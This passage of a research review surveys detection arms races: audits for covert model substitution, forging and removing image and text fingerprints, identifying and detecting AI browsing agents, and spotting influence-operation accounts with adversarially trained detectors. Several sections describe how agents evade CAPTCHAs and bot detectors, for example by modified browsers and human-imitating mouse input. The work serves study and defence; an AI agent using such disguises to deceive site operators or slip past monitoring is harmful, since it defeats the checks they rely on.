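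A provider can also swap the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit that can detect this. When 10% of requests went to a substitute model, the audit caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. If 1 provider in 20 cheats this way, an auditor with a 69% detection rate and a 6.9% false-alarm rate would accuse about 100 of every 1,000 providers, and only about a third of the accusations would be right.

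Honest services can also differ from the reference model. *AgentProv* (2026) found that the standing instructions a provider adds to each request were enough to make text-based audits wrongly flag honest providers. Its audit instead compares which tools a model calls in set situations, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested.

### Removing and forging image fingerprints

*Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) compared removal with forgery for 14 methods of attributing images to one of 12 generators. The generators were all trained on the same collection of faces, and guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Removal succeeded if the method attributed the image to any other generator, while forgery required it to pick a particular one that the researchers had chosen at random. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 2.5% of the brightness range, too little to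 see, and either had the method itself or trained a surrogate on images from the 12 generators. The table shows six of the methods.

| What the method examines | Accuracy without attack | Removal, full access | Removal, surrogate | Forgery, full access | Forgery, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a neural network | 98.5% | 100% | 78.2% | 99.6% | 5.7% |
| Frequency statistics of small blocks | 94.9% | 100% | 92.7% | 98.9% | 14.0% |
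| Pixel values that occur together | 91.0% | 97.5% | 84.8% | 51.6% | 11.3% |
| Deviation from real images, in frequencies | 84.2% | 31.1% | 70.6% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Noise left over after smoothing | 66.7% | 100% | 9.6% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| Deviation from real images, in pixels | 63.8% | 91.4% | 2.3% | 16.4% | 0.0% |

Forgery was harder than removal throughout. With 12 candidate models, any of the eleven wrong answers counts as a successful removal, but only one counts as a successful forgery. With only two candidates, the attacks would be identical. Using a surrogate, attackers forged at most 25.5% of images against any of the 14 methods. That figure may be too high, because Yao and Juarez counted an attack as successful if any of six settings worked, and an attacker who can't query the real method wouldn't know which one to use. Removal often doesn't require a surrogate. For example, ordinary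 resizing made the method based on frequency statistics fail on 81% of images.

More accurate methods tended to be easier to attack, and none of the 14 methods was both accurate and robust in every setting. The two methods in the table that best resisted surrogate-model attacks named the wrong generator for about a third of unaltered images, so an investigator who chose them for their robustness would often blame the wrong developer even without an adversary.

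### Forged text and a signature that is hard to forge

Forgery works better on text than on images. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite summaries by Gemini, Claude, Grok or GPT so that they would pass as another of the four's work. They trained it with a surrogate classifier and tested it on held-out ones. The held-out classifiers attributed 85.9% of unaltered summaries to the right model and an average of about 5% to each wrong one. After rewriting, they attributed 60.8% of summaries, and 70.2% of summaries of news articles, to the model the forger had chosen. The smaller number of candidate models probably explains part of the difference from images. The rewriter could also change every word, while the image attackers had to keep their changes invisible.

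Whether forging or removing a fingerprint matters more depends on how a match is used. Removal leaves the output's source unknown, but a forged match can lead to an accusation against a developer who had nothing to do with the output. When forgery is this easy, a match on style alone is weak grounds for an accusation.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a natural fingerprint with the opposite strengths. The last steps of a language model's calculation confine its scores for the next token to the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, whose shape depends on the model's parameters. Anyone who knows the ellipse can check whether a set of scores lies on it. A forger would first have to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs, and the time this takes grows with the sixth power of the model's width (the number of values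 it uses to represent each token). Finlayson and colleagues worked out the ellipse for a tiny model with a width of 64. At a width of 4,096, common among models with about 8 billion parameters, it would take almost 70 billion times as long. However, a provider can remove the fingerprint simply by returning the text without the scores. A match is therefore strong evidence that the model produced the output, but the lack of a match is very weak evidence that it didn't.

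### Which model is driving a browsing agent

A website can try to identify a model without seeing any of its writing. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon while a script recorded their clicks, scrolling and key presses. They assumed that the site had already recognized the visitor as an AI agent, which the next section covers. In their scenario, the site is hostile and identifies the model in order to choose an attack that works against that model.

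The paper's headline F1 score of 96% is for one model on one of four sets of tasks. Averaged over all 14 models, the best classifier scored 73% to 79%, depending on the tasks, while guessing would score about 7%. Scores were much lower for short visits, averaging 27% after 10 recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, compared with 75% for whole sessions.

Models that the classifier was not trained on are a bigger problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of the training data in turn and tested whether the classifier could flag it as unknown. The AUROC was above 0.6 for most models and reached 0.84 for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models to identify when it was included in training, but when it was left out, its AUROC was below 0.5 on three of the four sets. This means the classifier tended to rate it as more familiar than the models it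 was trained on.

The fingerprint also depends on the setting. A classifier trained on one set of Wikipedia tasks scored only 41% to 50% on the other set, and classifiers trained on one website scored below 30% on the other. In a test with six models, changing the harness (the software that connects the model to the browser) reduced the score to between 10% and 21%, about the same as guessing. Training on sessions from both harnesses raised it back to between 74% and 81%.

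Lugoloobi and colleagues did not train any agent to hide, so their results don't cover an adversary that learns. They tested two simple disguises, random delays between actions and a prompt that prescribed a fixed way of browsing. In a test with four models, the prompt cut the classifier's score from 92% to 44%, but retraining on sessions with the same prompt raised it to 96%. The prompt changed how all the models behaved but did not make them behave alike. Retraining on all 14 models takes about three seconds, but the site first needs labeled sessions from agents using the same disguise. These would be harder to get if the disguise were private or kept changing.

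## Telling browsing agents from people

Website operators have to detect that a visitor is an agent before they can identify the model driving it. Some operators want to stop automated account creation or ticket scalping, and others want to charge agents for access or exclude them from visitor statistics. Many agents do harmless tasks for their users, so an operator who recognizes one may still let it in.

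### What a website can observe

Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026), in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, sort the evidence that a visit leaves into four kinds:

- Network evidence includes the way the visitor's software opens an encrypted connection and the headers it sends with each request.
- The browser fingerprint is the set of properties that the browser reports, such as its fonts, screen size and number of processor cores.
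- Automation evidence comes from software that controls the browser, which may set a flag or define variables that an ordinary browser lacks.
- Behavioral evidence consists of cursor paths, clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI agents from two older kinds of bot. Scrapers download a page's code without running its scripts. Automation frameworks such as Selenium and Playwright operate a real browser but follow instructions a programmer wrote in advance, so an unexpected CAPTCHA often stops them. An AI browsing agent also operates a real browser, often through one of these frameworks, but a language model reads each page and chooses the next action. Some agents run in the cloud, while others run on the user's computer and share its IP address, which usually has a good reputation.

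Recordings of an agent's behavior contain two kinds of traces. A trace of a tool comes from the software that carries out an action. For example, a click may have no cursor movement before it because the software sent it straight to a button. A trace of behavior, such as the time a visitor takes to respond to a new form field, comes from whoever chooses the action. A trace of a tool disappears when the same model uses different software, and it appears when a person uses the agent's software.

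### Seven agents that did not try to hide

For the FP-Agent study of May 2026, whose detector served as an example at the start, Wang and colleagues recorded about 1,000 visits by each of seven agents. These visits were spread over three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. The researchers also recorded 546 visits by 56 students.

Cursor movement distinguished all seven agents from people. The agents' cursors jumped straight to each target, with a single movement event followed immediately by a click, while people produced a continuous stream of movement. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Typing differed between agents, as the table shows.

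| Agent | How it entered text |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted it with Ctrl+V, even when its browser reported a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V |
| Atlas, Comet | Triggered a paste through software |
| Claude for Chrome | Changed the field directly; when told to type, left less than 1 millisecond between keys |
| Browser Use | Typed with about 5 milliseconds between keys |
| Skyvern | Typed with about 10 milliseconds between keys, but only the last 20 characters of a longer text |
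| Manus | Typed with about 1 millisecond between keys, holding each for about 53 |

Most of these traces come from the agents' tools. Wang and colleagues read the code of the two open-source agents and found Skyvern's 10-millisecond gap and 20-character limit written into it. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds, but the website recorded about 5, probably because the browser processed delayed events in bursts. A programmer could change any of these settings without changing the model.

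A classifier that used only behavior distinguished the seven agents from the students with an F1 score of 0.999. Browser fingerprints alone scored 0.82. On a task that was not in the training data, behavior alone scored between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task, and adding browser fingerprints raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97.

The browser fingerprints may have helped partly because the classifier had learned to recognize the researchers' computers. Nilforushan and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the seven agents had run on only seven devices. Their own classifier, which used technical evidence but no behavioral data, had an AUROC of 0.980 on new browser configurations but only 0.618 on new devices.

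Wang and colleagues also turned on the two controls for AI bots in the free plan of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which its directory lists as a verified bot, so it probably relied on the agent identifying itself. The other six agents completed their tasks. FP-Agent detected all seven, but the comparison favors it because Wang and colleagues had trained it on labeled visits by the same agents to the same site, while Cloudflare's free controls largely target crawlers.

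### Agents that passed every defense

Fayolle and colleagues tested a wider range of defenses in early 2026. They built nine protected websites, seven with a single defense and two with a combination. The defenses included a file with a request that bots stay away, two CAPTCHA systems, a computing puzzle that the visitor's browser must solve, and several Cloudflare products. Six agents then tried to open each site and submit a form.

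OpenClaw passed every defense, and so did Claude for Chrome when it ran on one of the two models tested. The other four agents each failed at least one. The most effective defense was Prosopo, a CAPTCHA that requires the visitor to work out what to click and then click it reliably.

The agents that got through were still recognizable. Fayolle and colleagues trained classifiers to tell agents, automation frameworks and people apart using technical evidence and no behavioral data.

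| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| IP address and network | 59.6% |
| Both of the above | 80.6% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% |
| All of the above | 99.3% |

The 99.3% comes from a narrow sample. All the human visits came from two Linux laptops, which also ran the local agents, and the training and test data came from the same machines. The result shows that the tools differed from one another in this setup, but it gives little indication of how often the classifier would flag a stranger with an unusual computer.

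Fayolle and colleagues tested two of the agents with and without their stealth modes, and found that stealth mostly made them easier to detect. Crawl4AI passed Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile in its ordinary mode but failed both in stealth mode, though stealth got it past Cloudflare's free bot blocking. Its stealth mode overwrites some of the browser's properties, which then contradict others, and reports a permission setting that no real browser uses. In stealth mode, the cloud version of Browser Use failed two defenses that it passed in ordinary mode. About 98% of its stealth visits came from data-center addresses, compared with 2% of its ordinary ones.

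A real browser's properties are consistent with one another, so a disguise that changes one of them can create a new fingerprint. This helps a defender only against developers who are careless about consistency.

### A detector with a class for agents

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (July 2026) tested what happens when a detector has never encountered an agent. They trained four models to separate people from bots, using simulated bot sessions and recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs. They then ran the models on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright.

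| Model | Agents classified as human |
|---|---|
| MLP (a basic neural network) | 39.1% |
| SAINT (a transformer for tabular data) | 34.5% |
| Random forest (decision trees that vote) | 30.0% |
| XGBoost (decision trees that correct one another) | 0% |

Choudhary and colleagues then added agents as a third class and trained three kinds of model on examples of all three classes. In ten runs each, the models identified every agent in the test data and never mistook a person or a bot for an agent.

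Choudhary and colleagues attribute the earlier misses to the lack of a separate class for agents, since a model with two labels has to call an agent either a person or a bot. But adding the third class also gave the models their first examples of agents. They acknowledge that a two-class model would catch agents if its training data labeled them as bots, though it could not then treat them differently from other bots. The lack of examples therefore explains the misses better than the lack of a label. The figures of 30% to 39% are also weak evidence about commercial detectors, because 35% of the simulated bots produced no mouse, scroll or keyboard events.

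The next experiment disguised the agent's actions at five levels:

1. No disguise.
2. Cursor paths and pauses that follow hand-written rules.
3. Cursor paths from a GAN trained on human movements.
4. The same paths with more human-like timing.
5. Replayed recordings of real people's cursor movements.

The three-class detectors missed none of the 2,299 sessions in any run. They missed none of the 524 replayed sessions, so the true miss rate for such sessions is probably below about 0.6%. The 1,025 undisguised sessions are weaker evidence because about 70% of them were in each detector's training data.

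### Why no disguise worked

The disguises changed the cursor's path and timing, but Playwright still delivered the actions, and it doesn't produce the dense stream of movement and wheel events that a physical mouse does. Even when the agent replayed a person's cursor path, the final click reached the page without the usual movement leading up to it.

Choudhary and colleagues searched for the smallest set of behavioral features that would still work. Two features, the rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in click duration, were enough to catch every agent without mistaking any person or bot for one. They had also designed four features to capture the rhythm of an agent that pauses while waiting for its model's output and then acts in a burst, but removing all four did not make the detector less accurate. They conclude that their detector identifies automation software rather than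 an AI's reasoning.

Part of the signal may also come from how the data were recorded. The human sessions involved only mouse movements, with no typing or scrolling. Choudhary and colleagues checked whether this mattered by removing every feature tied to the task, and detection remained perfect. But the human data were cursor positions sampled at regular intervals, typically 240 times a second, while the agent data were browser events. Removing task features does not correct for that difference, which could affect the rate of mouse events in particular.

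The experiment also had no adversary that learned from the detector. Choudhary and colleagues fixed the five levels in advance, no agent received the detector's scores, and the GAN learned only from its own discriminator. The detector with perfect results was tested only against a fixed list of attacks, and that kind of evidence proved unreliable for image detectors.

All five levels also used Playwright. Choudhary and colleagues expect their detector to work on other tools that control Chrome through the same interface, but have not tested this. They think an agent whose input passes through the operating system, as a physical mouse's does, would probably evade it.

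### Changing the browser and the behavior together

Nilforushan and colleagues tested a different input method in a study published in November 2026. Their agent, DarkAgent, combines a modified browser that hides signs of automation with models trained on recordings of people to generate mouse movements and typing. The researchers could switch on each part separately, so they could measure what each contributed.

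They ran the released version of FP-Agent's behavioral detector on 30 sessions of each combination, and a combined detector on 12 sessions of each. The combined detector flags a visit if the behavior looks automated, the browser looks unfamiliar, or pieces of technical evidence contradict one another.

| Browser | Mouse and typing | FP-Agent's average probability of a human | Flagged by the combined detector |
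|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard automation | 8% | 12 of 12 |
| Ordinary | Imitates people | 100% | 12 of 12 |
| Modified | Standard automation | 0% | 12 of 12 |
| Modified | Imitates people | 100% | 0 of 12 |

FP-Agent failed to detect agents that moved the mouse like a person, whichever browser they used. None of the seven agents in its training data had moved the cursor continuously, so it had apparently learned to classify any continuous movement as human. Crude public tools for imitating mouse movements also evaded detection, although a classifier trained on their output could distinguish that output from human movement almost perfectly.

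The combined detector failed only when both parts changed. With 12 sessions, though, a detector that catches one in five such agents would miss all 12 about 7% of the time. The combined detector's false-positive rate was 2.58% on people from the FP-Agent study, who used desktop computers. At that rate, if 1,000 of a website's 100,000 sessions came from agents and the detector caught them all, it would also flag about 2,550 human sessions, and only 28% of its flags would be right.

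On live websites with commercial defenses, DarkAgent got through in 71 of 80 tasks (89%). The best earlier system got through in 77%, but other people ran those tests at a different time.

Classifiers trained on the older imitation tools did no better than guessing on DarkAgent's mouse movements and typing. Training on DarkAgent's own output helped only partly, giving an AUROC of 0.72 for single mouse movements and 0.68 for typed text.

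Larger differences showed up over a whole session. AgentShield, a released detector for visitors who fill in forms, flagged none of DarkAgent's ten sessions. But a new classifier distinguished the mouse behavior of an earlier DarkAgent version from that of people in similar sessions, with an AUROC of 0.986. Nilforushan and colleagues traced the difference mainly to the timing between two actions. After they corrected the timing, the AUROC fell to 0.782. In effect, the researchers carried out one round of co-evolution, acting as both attacker and defender. The comparison involved only ten agent sessions and 11 human ones.

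One remaining difference seems to come from the agent itself. When a form revealed a new field, DarkAgent took between 3.3 and 4.2 seconds to respond, while people took between 2.2 and 9.0. The agent has to read the page and wait for its model to plan the next step, so this delay reflects its behavior more than a missing mouse event does. A developer can easily slow an agent down but can't make it respond faster than its model runs. Faster models would remove this limit, so the difference may not last.

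DarkAgent shows that a static detector can fail even against an adversary that gets no feedback from it. DarkAgent's models imitated people and never trained on a detector's verdicts, so its results are not a full test of a learning adversary.

### A learner against reCAPTCHA

An early attempt to beat a deployed detector with a learning program targeted Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which gives each visitor a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means almost certainly human. In *Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Akrout, Feriani and Akrout treated the web page as a grid and trained a program to move the mouse across it to a button. They counted a score of 0.9 as success, and the program succeeded in 97.4% of 1,000 runs.

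Despite the title, the program may have learned little about the detector. Akrout and colleagues describe training the program on a simulated grid and then applying it to the real page, so they seem to have used Google's scores only to evaluate it, not to train it. They tested only one page and left open whether Google would detect the pattern across several pages.

It is also unclear how much mouse movement mattered. When the program moved in steps of ten pixels, reCAPTCHA flagged it in more than 20% of runs, which suggests that movement had some effect. But other evidence could outweigh it. Sessions that ran through Selenium always scored low, even when a person was using the browser, so reCAPTCHA was clearly detecting traces of the tool. Connecting through Tor, a network that hides the visitor's address, also lowered the score, and being logged in to a Google account raised it. *Robot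 Visions* (2026) describes a risk system that draws on browser characteristics, cookies and browsing history. Better mouse movement can't give a new bot years of account history, and the paper notes that a user with a good reputation may skip the visual challenge entirely.

Newer work treats the contest more explicitly as one between two learners. *Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) models agents that operate mobile phones and try to minimize the difference between their behavior and a person's, while a detector tries to find them. Unmodified agents were easy to detect because their touch movements were unnatural.

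### Scoring the whole session

In July 2026 Cloudflare launched Precursor, which scores a visitor's behavior throughout a session. The only account of how it works comes from the company. Elmore and Wolters write in *Introducing Precursor* that Cloudflare adds a script to a customer's web pages that records pointer movement, keystroke timing, page visibility, and which part of the page is active. The system checks these signals against each other, for example, confirming that typing occurs only when a text field is selected. The evidence accumulates, so a bot cannot clear its record by reloading the page.

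Elmore and Wolters argue that bots can already look human for short periods, and that having to simulate a full session makes them more expensive to build and less reliable. They give no catch rate or false-positive rate.

The argument is plausible, because averaging helps with mouse movements as it does with texts from one source. The classifier trained on DarkAgent's movements had an AUROC of 0.72 on a single movement. Averaging its scores over ten independent movements would raise that to about 0.97, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. But one visitor's movements, like one writer's texts, are not independent. Cloudflare also says that, for privacy reasons, it does not tie these signals to accounts or lasting profiles, so it can't correct for personal habits by comparing visitors with their own past behavior.

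A few weeks after the launch, Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, reported 206 million Precursor evaluations in 24 hours. They found that suspicious behavior often begins partway through a session, so a single check at the start would miss it. Some sessions also switch from a person to an agent and back, as when a shopper hands the checkout to an assistant. A detector that gives each session one label would mislabel part of such a session.

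Lee and Elmore also describe plans to make Cloudflare's defenses harder to learn from. If a website always blocks suspected bots in the same way, their developers can probe it and work out the rules, so Cloudflare intends to let customers randomly block, challenge or admit them. It also plans a continuously updated detection model, because bots can adapt within hours or even minutes. These measures would limit the adversary's feedback and keep the detector from being static, two conditions that the weak claim leaves out. Cloudflare has not published evidence of how well they work.

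### Bots that pose as agents

Once websites start admitting AI agents, other bots have a reason to imitate them. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports findings from Cequence, which sells bot defenses. During one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors, because attackers were trying stolen passwords. The fake agent made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries that week. Signed identities for agents, covered in a later section, are meant to prevent this kind of impersonation.

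Cequence also found a genuine agent that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. It made up to 32,000 requests a day to a telecom company's websites, where it signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. A browser update exposed it, because the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while the share of the agent's traffic on the new version went from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a whole fleet of browsers. This pattern would not have been visible in any single visit. The company judged the traffic automated but harmless and let it continue under monitoring.

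Telling agents from people is therefore only part of the problem. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products. Cequence advises websites to judge visitors by what they do and to reserve extra checks for steps such as payments and account changes. At one consumer brand, behavioral analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorized login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of that traffic had scored too low for conventional bot detection to catch.

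A visitor that only tries to sign in, and always fails, is suspicious whether it is a person, a script or an agent. An attacker can easily change a cursor path, but testing stolen passwords requires many sign-in attempts, most of which fail. The attacker can spread those attempts over more sessions and addresses, but still has to make them.

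## Social media accounts run for influence operations

An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to shape public opinion through accounts that hide who runs them. The best-known operator is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organization in St. Petersburg. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes how, in May 2016, two IRA Facebook pages posing as rival American groups drew protesters and counterprotesters to the same Islamic center in Houston.

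People run many of these accounts, so besides recognizing automation, a detector has to distinguish people who post for an organized campaign from people who post for themselves, often about the same subjects.

### What posting behavior reveals

Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, studied 12,064 Reddit users, 99 of whom Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency (IRA). The IRA accounts followed one action with another within a minute 25.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% for ordinary users. They were also more likely to go over 72 hours without acting (4.4% compared with 1.3%). They rarely replied to anyone, and about half of them mostly started new threads.

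The detector in this study describes each account by how often it takes each kind of action in each situation, without using what the user writes, and a classifier compares those descriptions. Schneider and colleagues report the results as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for operation accounts and legitimate ones. The F1 score for one class is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the share of that class the detector finds, so it is low if either is low. On a test with equal numbers of both classes, guessing scores about 0.5, and a detector that catches 85% of operation accounts and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate ones scores about 0.87.

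The best behavioral version scored 0.949, while a classifier that read the text scored 0.912. The gap was much wider for new accounts. After three actions, the behavioral version scored 0.914 and the text classifier scored 0.742.

These scores come from a single operation, so the same organization ran both the training accounts and the test accounts. Schneider and colleagues also checked robustness by replacing actions at random, and the simplest version still scored 0.909 with 40% of the actions replaced. But an operator who wanted to hide would instead change the actions that matter for detection, for example by replying more.

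### Why detectors miss the next campaign

Detectors of influence operations learn from campaigns that platforms have already exposed, and much of what they learn applies only to those campaigns. In a second paper, *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained three detectors on one state's accounts at a time. The detectors had a mean F1 of 0.84 to 0.92 on other accounts run by the same state, but only 0.52 to 0.55 on accounts run by a different state, barely better than guessing. Evasion can't explain the drop, because the archived accounts had stopped posting before anyone built these detectors.

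The operations in the archives work differently. The automation service IFTTT sent about 43% of the tweets in one Chinese archive, while accounts linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, sent 87% of theirs through Twitter's own website. Training a detector on automated posting therefore does little to help it recognize people typing into a browser.

Some habits carry over from one platform to another. Tian and Rizoiu trained detectors on Twitter accounts and used them to find IRA accounts on Reddit. The best text detector had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.98 when they trained it on Reddit. A detector that used only the hours at which accounts posted reached 0.92, because IRA accounts posted during Moscow office hours on both platforms. Posting pace carried over poorly (0.72). Ranking Reddit accounts by posts per day gave an AUROC of 0.125, well below the 0.5 expected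 by chance, because IRA accounts posted more than ordinary users on Twitter but less on Reddit.

Posting during office hours is a sign of organized work, but it does not identify the organization. A score trained on the posting hours of Iranian accounts also ranked the IRA's Reddit accounts well above ordinary ones, with an AUROC of up to 0.88. Thresholds did not carry over between platforms, since one chosen on Reddit flagged 99% of ordinary Twitter accounts. An operation could also change its posting hours by scheduling posts or, at extra expense, hiring a night shift.

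*Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (2024) found much better transfer. Its detector, trained on the IRA campaign that Twitter released in October 2018, caught about 94% of 25,667 accounts from other campaigns and flagged 11 of 629 legitimate ones. The choice of legitimate accounts may explain part of the difference, because Tian and Rizoiu matched theirs to the campaigns by topic and activity, which removes the easiest cues. Training size also matters, as detectors trained on campaigns with only a few accounts performed poorly.

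Recent training data is scarce. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) describes existing collections as obsolete, private or tied to one campaign, and adds matched legitimate accounts for 26 campaigns. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, recalls that Twitter shared six datasets with researchers in October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. In August 2026, the company, now called X, announced its first public takedown in years.

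Another approach doesn't use labels. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2026) fits a model to the posting times of all accounts, flags those whose timing is improbable under the model, and adjusts the result with a language model's judgment. This can work on a new campaign as long as its accounts are rare and unusual, but an adversary that learns would try to make them less unusual.

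### Early bots that learned to hide

Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) used a genetic algorithm to simulate an adversary that learns in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. They wrote each Twitter account's history as a string of letters, with different letters for tweets, replies and retweets. An existing detector looked for groups of accounts whose strings had suspiciously long stretches in common. The genetic algorithm repeatedly altered and recombined groups of bots, keeping those whose shared stretches looked most like those of real users. The detector's F1 fell from 0.923 on ordinary bots to 0.298 on the evolved ones, and it missed 79% of the evolved bots.

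The evolved bots had a new weakness in that each bot's sequence of actions was almost completely random. Its normalized entropy was near 1, while real users averaged 0.8 because they favor certain actions. The algorithm had matched the statistic that the detector used but made the entropy unrealistic. Cresci and colleagues suggest adding entropy to the detector, but a later bot could match that too.

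*Socialbots on Fire* (Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee, 2021) used reinforcement learning to train a bot to gain followers in a simulated network while evading detection. A fixed detector with an F1 of about 0.90 checked the bot after every 20 actions, using counts and ratios of the bot's own actions, all of which the bot could control. The bot learned to collect ordinary followers first, and in 98% of cases it survived until it had won every available follower. Versions that used the same evasion strategy but pursued the most influential users first survived in only 56% to 64% of cases, because winning over an influential user takes repeated contact, which the detector can pick up.

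The detectors in both experiments were static. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained the detector as well. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote several versions of a bot's tweets and trained on the ones that the detector rated most and least human. The detector then trained on the bot's new tweets. The detector's F1 score against the current bot still fell from 0.851 to 0.550, leveling off in the last two rounds. Later detectors did better than earlier ones on average across all versions of the bot, but the bot improved faster.

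### Ten games and one detector

Tian and Rizoiu built IO-AI to give a detector more varied opponents than archived campaigns provide. They started with data that Twitter released between October 2018 and February 2021 on 20 campaigns it had attributed to state-backed operators. They used 12 campaigns for training and held out eight.

A simulated agent acts as an operator's account. It reads the account's history and decides which of 28 emotion labels the next post should carry, whether to write an original post or retweet, and how long to wait, from ten seconds to a day. A fixed language model then writes the text.

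The detector reads the account one post at a time. After each post it can flag the account, pass it as legitimate or wait for more evidence. It gains one point for a correct final decision and loses one for a false positive, two for a miss and a small amount for each wait. The agent can see whether the detector is still monitoring the account and what it finally decides, but not the detector's score.

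The agents have three possible starting points:

- A cloned agent imitates the archived accounts.
- An engagement-trained agent begins as a clone, then learns to choose posts that a separate model predicts will draw more reactions.
- An evasion-trained agent begins as a clone, then learns to get past a fixed detector that Tian and Rizoiu use for nothing else.

From each of the three starting points, an agent pursues evasion, engagement, or both with equal weight, which makes nine games. In a tenth game, the detector trains against a clone that never learns. In the nine adaptive games, the agent and the detector take turns training, as in a GAN. Each also trains partly against earlier versions of its opponent so that it can still handle strategies the opponent has dropped.

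Tian and Rizoiu then ran the final agent from every game against the final detector from every game. They ranked the agents by their average miss rate across the ten detectors and used the ranking to train one new detector. They started with the agent that was easiest to catch and added the next one when the detector's error rates were low enough or a time limit was reached.

The detector trains most often against the agents it currently misses most. The probability that it trains against agent k is proportional to exp(λMₖ), where Mₖ is its current miss rate against that agent and λ sets how strongly training concentrates on agents with high miss rates. If λ were 5 and the miss rates against three agents were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the detector would train against the third agent about 74% of the time. It would still train against the other two often enough to retain its ability to detect them.

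### A fresh attack on each detector

The table compares the full method with a static detector trained on the 12 archived campaigns, a detector trained in games against only evasion-trained agents, and one trained on all ten agents in random order. The last column reports a re-attack, in which Tian and Rizoiu froze each detector, trained new agents for 100 rounds to evade it from each of the three starting points, and measured how many got through. It shows the result for the most successful starting point.

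| Detector | Miss rate, original agents | False-positive rate | Worst miss rate after re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, 12 campaigns | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Co-evolved with evasion-trained agents | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| All ten agents, random order | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Full IO-AI, easiest to hardest | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The fall in the miss rate from 0.43 to 0.15 overstates the full method's advantage, because the full method was trained on the agents used in the test and the static detector was not. The re-attack is a fairer comparison because each detector faces new agents trained specifically to evade it. New agents from two of the starting points evaded the static detector more than half the time after fewer than 20 rounds of training, but no new agent did so against the full method.

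The re-attack also shows the danger of training against a single kind of opponent. The detector that co-evolved with evasion-trained agents had learned to counter one style of evasion, and it missed 31% of new agents that started the same way but 64% of those that started as clones.

The full detector comes closest so far to contradicting the weak claim that a static detector fails against an adversary with feedback. Tian and Rizoiu did not update it during the re-attack, and it still caught at least 77% of agents that had trained on its decisions. However, its miss rates rose by six to eight percentage points in 100 rounds, and the experiment doesn't show where the rise would stop. The new agents also had the same starting points and three choices as the agents the detector had trained on. An operator with a different kind of move, such as dividing the work among many quiet accounts, might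 evade it more often.

The cloned agents were also penalized for straying too far from the archived accounts' behavior. In the original games, removing this penalty let them evade detection five to eight percentage points more often. Cloned agents also produced the full detector's worst result, 0.23, so a re-attack without the penalty could well have exceeded that figure.

Training on simulated agents also helped with real campaigns that the detector had not seen. The table gives macro F1 on balanced tests.

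| Detector | New accounts, training campaigns | Unseen actor | Unseen actor, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, 12 campaigns | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| All ten agents, hardest to easiest | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| All ten agents, random order | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| IOHunter | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Full IO-AI, easiest to hardest | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Training order mattered about as much as the variety of opponents. Starting with the hardest agents eliminated most of the benefit, perhaps because a detector that misses nearly everything gets little useful feedback, like a GAN's generator early in training.

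IOHunter, an earlier detector by other researchers, scored within 0.02 of IO-AI on unseen actors, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. IOHunter uses links between accounts, such as similar tweets, hashtags and posting times, as well as what each account writes. Those links may therefore help detect new campaigns about as much as adversarial training does. IO-AI's lead was larger on simulated agents, where it scored 0.78 to 0.87 and IOHunter scored 0.60 to 0.79, but again IO-AI had trained on those agents.

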